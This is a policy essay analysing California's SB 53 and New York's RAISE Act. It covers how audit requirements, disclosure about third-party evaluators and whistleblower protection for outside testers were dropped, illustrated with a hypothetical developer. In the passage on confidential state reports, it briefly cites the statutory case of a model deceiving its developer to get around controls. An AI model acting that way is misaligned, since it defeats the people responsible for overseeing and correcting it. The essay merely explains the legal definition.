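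In the Working Group's report, Bommasani and colleagues discuss how to decide which developers a law should cover, but they do not propose tiers of obligations. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* says the group proposed three tiers, with full third-party evaluation required for high-risk frontier models. The law firm also puts the number of public comments at over 100, whereas the group reports over 60.

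The group's wording could support a law with or without an audit requirement, because it favored independent verification but the only assessment duty it clearly favored was disclosure. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations, and it did so again in September, after the bill had changed. However, Bommasani and colleagues intended their principles to be taken together, including protection for evaluators. SB 53 therefore departs from their advice on outside assessment more clearly by omitting a safe harbor for evaluators than by omitting an audit.

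## How an audit duty was added to SB 53 and removed

Senator Wiener's first version of SB 53, introduced early in 2025, mostly protected whistleblowers at AI companies. Some supporters of AI safety rules were disappointed that he had left out SB 1047's reporting and audit duties, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records that the Senate passed this version 37–0 on May 28. Because the bill was without those duties, the vote is not evidence of what senators thought about audits or disclosure.

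Wiener rewrote the bill on July 8, three weeks after the Working Group published its final report. Eight days later, an Assembly committee added a yearly audit requirement. The September 5 text removed that requirement, cut what developers had to disclose about outside evaluators, and took whistleblower protection away from those evaluators.

| Version | Yearly audit | Disclosure about outside assessors | Whistleblower protection for outside assessors |
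|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the Senate, May 28 | None | None | Bill mainly protects workers at AI companies |
| July 8 | None | Results of assessments by contracted third parties, their time and access before release, their independence, and any limits on their testing or publication | Contractors and assessment firms |
| Committee amendments of July 16, printed July 17 | From 2030, on compliance with the developer's own protocol | As on July 8 | As on July 8 |
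| September 5, signed September 29 | None | A summary of the "extent" of third-party evaluators' involvement | None |

### The July 8 draft

The July 8 draft did not require an audit, but it would have required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol", which later drafts renamed the frontier AI framework. Developers would have had to describe in it how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments and how they would use third parties for testing, if at all.

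If a developer had hired a third party to assess a new model under its protocol, it had to publish the results in the model's transparency report. It also had to state how much time and access the third party had before release and whether it was independent. The developer had to describe any constraints it had placed on the testing, or on what the testers could tell the public or government officials. These requirements closely match what the Working Group wanted developers to disclose.

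Northfield, the hypothetical developer, would have had to publish its hired testers' count of 23 completed cyberattack exercises alongside its own staff's count of 17. If its contract prevented the testers from discussing their work, it would have had to disclose that too. Northfield could have redacted trade secrets and security details if it described what it removed and why. The draft left an obvious gap because a developer that hired no outside testers would have had no results to publish, and the duty did not extend to researchers who tested a model without a contract.

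Wiener also gave hired outsiders two legal protections, according to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The draft counted contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers as "employees" if they helped assess or manage catastrophic risk. A developer could not silence or punish them for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority that its activities posed a catastrophic risk or that it had broken the act, if they had reasonable cause to believe it. A separate clause prohibited contracts that would stop an assessment firm or its staff from making the same reports.

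The clause on firms prohibited silencing them but not retaliating against them, so Northfield could still have refused to rehire a firm that had spoken to the Attorney General. Neither protection covered statements to the press or the public, and neither helped independent researchers without a contract, the people the Working Group's safe harbor was meant for.

MultiState reported that Wiener called the July 8 text a "working draft" and promised more changes in response to feedback. He described one difference from SB 1047 as "No liability."

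### The committee's reasons for an audit

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on July 16 and proposed the audit, and Wiener agreed. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, authored two other bills on AI auditing, AB 1018 and AB 1405.

The committee argued that nobody should expect developers to assess themselves completely honestly, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It also noted that New York's RAISE Act then required audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. The committee did not want the legislature to wait for a catastrophe before requiring outside checks.

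The committee acknowledged that there were few qualified auditors, a problem critics had also raised about other auditing bills. It answered that if the market would not produce enough AI auditors on its own, government should help create demand for them. A start date of 2030 would give auditing firms what the committee called a "four-year runway".

Delaying the duty is a sensible way to deal with a shortage of auditors, since firms have little reason to train auditors whom nobody has to hire. But it works only if firms believe the duty will still exist when the date arrives. The committee cited no evidence that four years was the right delay, and developers could have released several generations of models before the first audit.

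The committee's use of the Working Group's report is less convincing. It presented the mandatory audit as one of the group's recommendations, although the group never said that developers must hire auditors. It also quoted the group's passage on the advantages of third-party evaluation, but a single hired auditor would have few of those advantages. The committee claimed that early independent audits of the energy industry could have altered the course of the climate crisis, while the Working Group had claimed only that third-party assessment could have helped policymakers make better decisions.

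Another July 16 amendment would have helped outsiders sooner by requiring developers to publish the thresholds they used to decide whether a model was dangerous, and to report whether each new model had reached them. The committee expected outside experts to test models against the same thresholds to check the developers' reports.

### The terms of the 2030 audit

The audit clause would have required every large developer to retain an independent third-party auditor at least once a year, starting January 1, 2030. It was section 22757.16 in the committee's amendments. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis*, an unedited analysis by an AI model, lists it as section 22757.14 in the printed bill.

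The auditor would have had to determine whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol over the past year and identify any instances of substantial noncompliance. The auditor would also have had to say whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance.

The question about clarity would have made vague promises less useful to developers. If Northfield had promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor could have reported that the promise was too vague to check. Northfield could still have passed by clearly promising to do very little testing and keeping that promise. The committee wrote that the state needed auditors who could also judge whether a developer's methods for reducing risk were appropriate, but the clause did not require auditors to do so. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required the auditor to consider whether the developer had taken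 reasonable care.

Developers would have had to give the auditor everything they had produced to comply with the act, and any other materials the auditor reasonably needed. The auditor's team had to include at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models, the broad class of AI models that the July bill regulated. The clause did not define "independent", require auditors to be licensed or assign any agency to write auditing standards, so a developer could have looked for a lenient auditor. The auditor could not knowingly misstate or omit material facts, but the maximum fine for breaking the rules was $10,000, compared with $10 million in SB 1047.

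The public would have learned very little from these audits. The developer would have had to keep the full report for five years but could have kept it private. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary, which the public could not have obtained through a records request. Once a year, the Attorney General would have published information from the summaries, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. Readers might have learned that a developer had cut its testing short, but not which one.

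The audits would have helped the Attorney General most. A summary that reported serious noncompliance could have prompted an investigation, and the Attorney General could have shared the summary with the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. Without an audit, the state would have to rely on employees, the developer's own documents or luck to find out that a company like Northfield had broken its protocol.

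The penalties for developers were also flawed. A developer that knowingly broke the law faced a fine of at most $100,000 if the violation did not create a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. If it did, the maximum was $1 million for a first offense and $10 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues later estimated that even the least demanding audit would cost at least three times the $100,000 maximum, so Northfield might have saved money by refusing to hire an auditor and paying the fine. Perhaps few companies would have tried this, because the narrow audit in SB 53 could have cost less than that estimate and a refusal would have drawn the Attorney General's attention.

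The committee approved the amended bill without opposition. FastDemocracy gives the vote as 9–0, while the committee itself later gave it as 10–0.

### The September cuts

The bill went next to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. The committee approved it 11–1 on August 29, with amendments. New versions followed on September 2 and September 5, and the September 5 version had no audit requirement.

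In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had narrowed since July, but did not date each one. At least one change came before the final rewrite. The July amendments had set a revenue threshold of $100 million, and the committee had already described a $500 million threshold in its analysis of the September 2 text.

The transparency report also had to cover less. Large developers now had to summarize their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. They no longer had to state how much access the evaluators had, whether they were independent, or what restrictions they worked under from the developer. Northfield could report that an outside firm had taken part without revealing that the firm had only two days or that its contract prevented it from publishing.

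Outside assessors lost their whistleblower protection at the same time. The September text protected only "covered employees", meaning a developer's own employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee noted that this excluded third parties such as auditors and red-teamers. Its summary of the September bill also no longer included the ban on contracts that silenced assessment firms.

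These two cuts may have mattered more in the short run than the loss of the audit. Under the July draft, Northfield would have had to disclose that it had restricted its testers, and could not have used the contract to stop them from warning the Attorney General. Those rules would have applied as soon as the act took effect in January 2026, four years before the first audit. Under the September text, Northfield could bar its testers from speaking without telling readers it had done so, and the act did not protect testers who reported the company anyway.

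Other changes weakened outside scrutiny. The July draft had required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally, but the September text required them only to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the ban on misleading statements no longer covered statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

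### What industry, Anthropic and the sponsors asked for

CalChamber and allied technology associations opposed the July 8 draft unless Wiener amended it. Several of their requests closely resemble the September changes. They wanted to replace the new transparency report with existing documents such as model cards, which would summarize evaluations in general terms and mention any third-party involvement. The September text let developers use a system card or model card as the report and required summaries, including the extent of third-party involvement. In September the associations said they appreciated the change to summaries. This is good evidence that the detailed disclosure requirement was dropped because industry objected to it, though others may have objected too.

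The loss of contractor protection is harder to trace to their July letter. The associations objected to the bill defining contractors as employees because they feared this could later cause confusion over who counts as an employee. They suggested the term "covered person" for both employees and contractors. They also worried that people could abuse the whistleblower rules and put trade secrets at risk. The September text adopted a similar term, "covered employee", but excluded contractors, which went further than the associations had asked in writing.

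The Chamber of Progress opposed the July 8 draft of SB 53 outright. It considered the definition of catastrophic risk vague and feared that detailed transparency reports would expose business strategies and weaknesses in models. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which had been in SB 1047 but was not in this draft.

CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still opposed the September text unless it changed further. They objected that it covered developers by size rather than by the risk of their models, and said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing penalties, and saw no need for special whistleblower rules for AI.

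Anthropic was not on the committee's list of supporters in July but was on the September list. The company wrote that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047, and it preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. It argued that the bill would turn practices that it and other leading developers already followed into legal duties. It warned that without such duties, companies building more powerful models could have a growing incentive to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, since a law based on its existing practices would require little change from it and would bind its rivals.

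The bill's three sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In a July letter, the Secure AI Project and allied groups wrote that the bill carried out four of the Working Group's recommendations: published safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Audits were not among the four. The groups reassured legislators that the bill's duties were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. A Senate floor analysis from September still quoted the letter, although the bill had changed considerably by then.

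### Why the audit was dropped

The committee that had added the audit gave the clearest explanation for its removal. In September, it wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", and it put the audit first on its list of changes. Opposition to the bill is therefore the most likely reason. But the committee gave the same explanation for all 13 changes, and it did not identify anyone who had asked for the audit to be removed.

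None of the letters that the committee quoted, for or against the bill, mentions the audit, but their dates make this weak evidence about whether companies objected to it. The trade associations dated their first letter July 12, four days before the committee added the audit. They and Anthropic wrote their September letters about a text that no longer contained it. Letters from late July and August, when the bill contained the audit, would be much better evidence, but the committee quoted none.

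Companies may have objected privately to the cost of audits, or to giving outsiders access to their internal records. They may also have feared that once an audit duty existed, later legislatures would bring the date forward or make the audits stricter. Wiener may have given up the audit duty to save other parts of the bill. This was a small concession in 2025, because the duty would have required nothing from developers until 2030 and a future legislature could restore it before then.

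Wiener also had to consider Governor Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill, SB 1047. Newsom had not criticized audits in his veto message, and neither of the committee's analyses records a position from his office on SB 53 or on the audit. Wiener could still reasonably have removed anything that made the new bill resemble SB 1047, whether or not the governor's staff asked him to, but his statements in the two analyses do not explain the removal.

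Cost to the state is a weaker explanation, even though the bill changed after the Appropriations Committee considered it. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on the bill, mostly on eight new staff, according to the Senate floor analysis. Removing the audit would have saved the state little, because developers would have paid for the audits themselves and the Attorney General would have received only a few summaries a year.

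Even after the concessions, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still on record in September as opposing the bill, and CalChamber's coalition still wanted amendments. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the new text had appeared only late the week before.

The Assembly passed the final version 59–7 on September 12 and the Senate approved it 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Assembly margin was much wider than SB 1047's 48–16 the year before, while the Senate vote was almost the same as that bill's 30–9. The lack of an audit requirement may have helped in the Assembly, but so may the smaller fines, lighter duties or the Working Group's support for disclosure. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

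## What SB 53 makes developers disclose about outside evaluators

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which Newsom signed, requires large frontier developers to disclose two things about outside assessment. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures it takes against them. Each of its transparency reports must also summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Smaller firms that train frontier models have neither duty. Their transparency reports need only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

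### Terms the act leaves undefined

The act defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not "third party", "third-party evaluator" or "extent". Northfield, the hypothetical developer, could therefore count a university laboratory, a paid consultancy or a freelancer who tried the model for one afternoon as a third-party evaluator. It might also try to count a sister company, because the act defines "affiliate" but does not rule out affiliates as third parties. A court would probably reject that. A court's view of a firm that checked Northfield's records without testing the model is harder to predict, because such a firm is an outsider but perhaps not an "evaluator".

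Specialists have summarized the reporting duty in different ways. The law firm ZwillGen says developers must disclose "whether" third-party evaluators were involved, which a yes or no would satisfy. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* refers to "the role of any third-party evaluators", which would require at least a description of their work. The statute's word, "extent", most naturally means how much the evaluators did. Northfield could report the number of days they worked, the number of tests they ran, or the share of its risk assessments they carried out.

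Northfield would not have to name the evaluators or disclose whether it paid them, whichever measure it chose. The report is due by the time the model is released, so it covers only what evaluators had done by then. If they found a serious problem a month later, Northfield would not have to update the report until it released a substantially modified version of the model. Northfield's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

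No state agency can settle these questions by regulation. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover the terms for outside assessors. Only the legislature can change the law, and unless it does, the meaning of "extent" will depend on a court.

A court would have some reason to read "extent" broadly. The act tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature declared that reporting by developers must be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". But a July draft listed access, independence and contractual limits, and legislators replaced that list with a single phrase. The act also only encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in their disclosures. This history makes it hard to argue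 that "extent" includes everything on the July list. The argument that it requires some indication of quantity is much stronger.

Two lesser provisions also affect outside testing. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so Northfield can give testers access before publishing a transparency report. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Northfield's model under an agreement that kept the test secret, Northfield might not have to disclose it.

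### When a promise of outside testing becomes binding

The act has more force over outside testing than these two disclosure duties suggest, because a large frontier developer must "comply with" the framework it publishes. If Northfield promises outside testing in its framework, it is legally required to follow through. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee chair, describing this as the basis of the July bill. She said developers would define their own protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them."

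The final text is firmer on compliance than the July 8 draft, which required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol but did not separately require them to comply with it. However, the draft required them to describe the protocol "in specific detail", and the final text does not.

The loss of that phrase matters because the act requires developers to do only what they have promised. Suppose Northfield writes in its framework, "Before every release, an outside firm will spend at least ten working days testing a version of the model without safeguards." If the firm gets six days, Northfield has broken the law. If Northfield instead writes, "We work with external experts where appropriate," it could release every model without outside testing and argue that it never considered such testing appropriate. The act therefore gives Northfield a reason to prefer the vaguer sentence.

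Northfield can also withdraw a promise, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. The act sets no standard for the justification and does not require advance notice. Northfield might drop the ten-day test on June 1, release a model on June 10 and publish the change on June 30. The Attorney General could argue that the published framework was still in force on June 10, and the text does not clearly resolve the point. Either way, the public would eventually learn that Northfield had dropped outside testing and see its stated reason, which a purely voluntary policy would not guarantee.

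### Three ways to report outside testing

Northfield has to write the part of its transparency report about outside evaluators. It could choose one of three statements, depending on what happened. The longest describes three weeks of testing by Harrow Labs, which is also a hypothetical firm.

| Northfield's statement | SB 53 as enacted | Draft of July 8, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "No third-party evaluators took part." | Complies if true | Not required in the transparency report |
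| "An outside firm tested the model." | Probably complies, though it gives little idea of the "extent" | Fails if Northfield hired the firm to carry out testing under its protocol |
| "We paid Harrow Labs to test the model for 15 working days before release. It had a version without safeguards but no access to our internal records. It got the model to complete 23 of 40 cyberattack exercises. It is not independent of us, and it may not publish its findings for 60 days." | Complies and goes well beyond the minimum | Satisfies the duties on results, access, independence and limits |

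Under the July draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized it, a developer that had hired no outside assessor could have left the subject out of its transparency report. The enacted text is stronger on this point. It requires every large developer to summarize the extent of outside involvement, so a developer with none would apparently have to say so. If Northfield's framework promised outside testing, then by stating that nobody took part, Northfield would also be admitting that it had not kept that promise.

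Under the enacted text, the Attorney General could argue that "An outside firm tested the model" discloses that outside testing took place but not its extent. Northfield would answer that the law requires only a summary. Writing "An outside firm tested the model for 15 days" would be much safer and would still leave out the result.

Northfield may have to disclose Harrow's count of 23 under a different provision. A transparency report must summarize the results of risk assessments done "pursuant to" the developer's framework, and this duty is not limited to assessments by the developer's own staff. If Northfield committed to the Harrow test in its framework, the result probably belongs in the report. If the framework did not mention outside testing, Northfield could argue that the test was a separate exercise. The July draft had the same gap, since it covered only outside assessments conducted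 pursuant to the developer's protocol. A company therefore has more control over which outside findings it publishes if it leaves outside testing out of its framework.

The full account would be the most useful to readers and the riskiest for Northfield. Northfield promises in its framework to hold back any model that completes 20 or more of the exercises. If it published that the model completed 23 and released it anyway, it would be giving evidence against itself. The act gives Northfield no legal benefit for the extra detail, and each added factual claim could turn out to be false.

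### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act does not expressly give anyone the right to inspect that version, though the Attorney General could presumably seek it as evidence in a lawsuit under SB 53. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand an unredacted audit report.

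Developers may rarely need to redact information about outside evaluations. The law does not require a description of the evaluator's access, so Northfield can leave out a paragraph about Harrow's access without explanation. If it included the paragraph but blacked it out, it would have to tell readers that something was missing and explain why. A longer list of required facts, like the one in the July draft, would have made the redaction rule more useful by forcing companies to account for each gap.

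Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. The ban applies wherever the statement appears, not only in the required documents, so it could cover an executive's interview as well as a system card.

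The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose Northfield's report gives its own staff's count of 17 exercises, concludes that the model is below the company's danger threshold and mentions that an outside firm tested it. Each claim might be accurate, but together they suggest that the outside firm agreed. If Northfield already knew that Harrow had counted 23, the Attorney General would have a good argument that the report was misleading. Northfield might reply that it honestly considered Harrow's result unrepresentative because customers would never receive a version without safeguards. A court would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable, which could require expert evidence about how to test models.

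If Northfield had not hired Harrow, it could have published the count of 17 in good faith. The exception sensibly protects companies from penalties for honest scientific mistakes. But it also means that a developer faces less risk under the ban if it knows less about its model, and outside testing is one way it would learn more.

### What the state receives in confidence

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before it has to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins only with deployment. Large developers must, however, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing.

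These summaries do not have to mention outside evaluators. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The act allows the office and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not expressly extend that permission to the internal-use summaries. The office's annual report to the legislature and the governor covers only safety incidents. If Harrow found a danger in a model that Northfield used only internally, the state might receive one line about it or nothing, and the public would probably never know.

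Confidentiality has a reasonable purpose, since a detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help attackers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that in September 2025 CalChamber and its allies warned that criminals and foreign adversaries would try to obtain the summaries, and called quarterly reporting unnecessary. Their security argument better justifies withholding technical details than withholding whether anyone outside the company had examined the model.

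Members of the public, presumably including evaluators, can report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public. Harrow's finding would not qualify as an incident anyway. An incident generally requires actual harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

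### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty under these provisions, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. A customer who relied on a false claim of outside testing could not, nor could an evaluator whose findings Northfield misrepresented. Either might have claims under other laws, which the act leaves intact.

A large frontier developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million for each one. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

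The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for a large frontier developer. For Northfield, with $800 million, it is 0.125%, or about 11 hours of revenue, and for a company with $50 billion it is 0.002%. The penalty alone therefore seems unlikely to deter many companies from releasing a valuable model, although the publicity of a lawsuit could cost them far more. The act does not explain how to count violations. If Northfield skipped a promised outside test for four models, the Attorney General could argue for four violations and a total of $4 million.

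Some descriptions of the law give a much higher maximum fine. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, for example, refers to fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations. That figure matches the Assembly committee's July 2025 amendments but is not in the law Newsom signed.

The final law allows higher fines for ordinary disclosure failures than the July amendments did, even though its overall maximum is $1 million rather than $10 million. The July amendments kept the $10 million maximum for repeated, dangerous violations but capped the fine at $100,000 for a knowing, harmless violation and $10,000 for an unknowing, harmless one. A first offender could avoid the $10,000 fine by correcting the problem within 30 days. The final law has no such grace period and allows fines of up to $1 million for any of these violations. If Northfield deliberately left outside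 evaluators out of a report on a harmless model, its maximum fine would be ten times higher under the final law than under the July amendments.

### Whether the duties are enforceable in practice

In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the most direct criticism of the law, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI called the law a good first step but objected that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and ARI feared that it would reach only "fairly egregious cases". ARI also quoted Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

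ARI's other main objection was that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. This objection is slightly overstated. The act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the Attorney General could argue that a page announcing inaction is not a framework. But a minimal set of protocols would meet the definition, and the minimum for outside assessment is even lower, because a framework might satisfy the clause on third parties by explaining that the company does not use them.

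ARI was arguing against copying SB 53 into federal law, so some of its criticism matters less for California. For instance, it worried that Congress would be slow to update a weak statute, but California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. The lack of verification is a problem in California's law and would also be one in a federal version.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, compares the act with ten principles for governing AI. It rates the act "vague" on accountability, partly because there is no audit requirement, and "partial" on transparency. These ratings are weak evidence that the law will fail, because the principles treat verified compliance as necessary, so any law without an audit requirement would be rated lower. The analysis also concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure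 of intentions", which is too harsh because transparency reports must summarize the results of risk assessments and the steps a developer took to follow its framework.

Supporters such as Anthropic answer that the law made voluntary commitments binding, and ARI agrees. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a binding commitment is worth when the company chooses the wording and nobody routinely checks whether the company has kept it.

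Anyone can detect some breaches from the public record. Northfield might publish no transparency report, omit outside evaluators from its report, or commit to outside testing in its framework and then report that none took place. An audit would add little in these cases, and the Attorney General could sue on the public documents alone.

But if Northfield promised ten days of outside testing, gave the firm six and reported only that "an outside firm tested the model", the two documents would look consistent. Northfield's staff and the firm would know about the missing days. The act would protect the employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents from retaliation if they reported the breach to the Attorney General, but it would not protect the firm, whose contract might forbid it to speak.

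## How New York's RAISE Act compares

New York's legislature also started with a yearly audit and ended with disclosure. California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a lighter bill, SB 53, a year later. New York legislators removed the audit from the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, before it reached Governor Kathy Hochul. She signed it in return for a promise to replace most of it with text close to SB 53.

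### The audit in the early versions

The original bill, as the New York State Assembly printed it, had an audit clause very similar to SB 1047's. Every year, a large developer would have had to hire a third party to check its compliance with the bill's safety duties, then publish the auditor's report with redactions.

Audits would have begun when the act took effect, 90 days after it became law, so auditing firms would have had little time to prepare. The bill required auditors to follow "best practices" but assigned no agency to write rules for them.

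But the duty would have been easier to enforce than SB 1047's. California's Attorney General could have sought a penalty only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat, while New York's could have sued a company just for failing to hire an auditor. New York's maximum fine was 5% of what the company spent on computing power to train its frontier models, or 15% for a later violation. Northfield, the hypothetical developer that spent $150 million, would have faced up to $7.5 million for a first violation and $22.5 million for a later one.

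New York reprints a bill after each amendment and adds a letter to its number. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk dates the Senate bill's A print to June 3, 2025, and its B print to June 9. The A print still required the yearly audit but changed the maximum fines to $10 million and $30 million, which lowered them for any company that had spent more than $200 million on computing power.

The B print, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no audit clause. It also lacks the A print's whistleblower protections, which covered a developer's employees and contractors who assessed risks for it. The B print drops the requirement that developers make their safety protocols specific enough for a third party to tell readily whether they had followed them. The Senate passed the B print on June 12, three days after it appeared, and Hochul signed the same text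 on December 19. The audit requirement was therefore removed before either house voted on the final bill, for reasons not given in the prints.

Although it didn't require an audit, the bill that passed was much stricter than SB 53. It required developers to have appropriate safeguards and prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If outside testers had got Northfield's model to complete 23 cyberattack exercises, the Attorney General could have argued that the release was illegal, whether or not Northfield had promised to hold such a model back. But the bill did not require Northfield to let anyone outside the company run the tests.

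### The California committee's mistake

On July 16, 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding an audit requirement to SB 53. The committee incorrectly wrote that the RAISE Act, as passed in New York, required an audit. Its analysis linked to an earlier version of the bill, the A print. About five weeks earlier, New York's Senate had passed the B print, which did not require an audit.

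Others made the same mistake. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a summary written after Hochul signed the bill, still lists a yearly independent audit as a requirement. The Working Group's final report, published on June 17, also mentions a New York bill with yearly audits, presumably this one. The New York State Senate's website may have contributed to the confusion, because a page for the bill there displays the text of the A print.

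The error invalidates one of the California committee's arguments for the audit, that it would match New York. California would have gone further. An accurate comparison would have given opponents an argument, since New York legislators had just considered a yearly audit and removed it. The committee's other arguments did not depend on New York, and its vote does not show whether the comparison persuaded any member.

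### How the chapter amendment changed the law

Hochul secured her changes through a chapter amendment, a later bill that legislators agreed to pass in return for her signature. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said she and the legislature had agreed on clarifications, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

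The chapter amendment, S 8828 from the New York State Senate (2026), went beyond "clarifications" and replaced the whole article that Hochul had signed. Her complaint had some basis, because the signed text did not define an "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards. But the amendment deleted the duties that used those terms instead of defining them. It also deleted the requirement to keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

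In place of these duties, legislators adopted most of SB 53's structure, including the requirements to publish transparency reports and to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. They also copied its declaration that disclosures must be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendment replaced much of the act's text with California's but kept several important provisions of the original.

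The text Hochul signed in December did not require developers to disclose anything about outside evaluators. The amendment added both of SB 53's disclosure duties on outside assessment. Readers of Northfield's transparency report would therefore learn more about outside testing under the amended act, but the state would no longer have the power to stop Northfield from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

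Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment moved the law's start date to January 1, 2027. But the original text was due to take effect 90 days after the December signing, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists it as in force from March 19. On a literal reading, the stricter original was in force for eight days. This probably made no practical difference, because both chambers had already approved its replacement.

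When the sponsors spoke publicly about lobbying, they mostly talked about opponents who wanted no law at all. In *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the governor's announcement of the signing on EIN Presswire, Bores said that supporters had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill" and overcome an attempt by President Trump and his donors to stop it through executive action. Eight days before the signing, Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. Gounardes accused "Big tech oligarchs" of putting profit ahead of safety.

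The lower fines and lighter duties look like concessions to industry, but neither sponsor named a company in the announcement or said which changes companies had asked for. Gounardes called the result "an enormous win", and Bores called it the country's strongest AI transparency law.

### The two final laws

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
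| Large developers | Revenue over $500 million, including affiliates | The same |
| Framework clause on third parties | Describe the approach to using them to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards | Describe "in detail" how the developer handles using them for the same purposes |
| Transparency report | Summarize the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
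| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| State office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Rulemaking on outside assessment | No agency can define the terms | The office can write rules to carry out the act and may add reporting or publication requirements |
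| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

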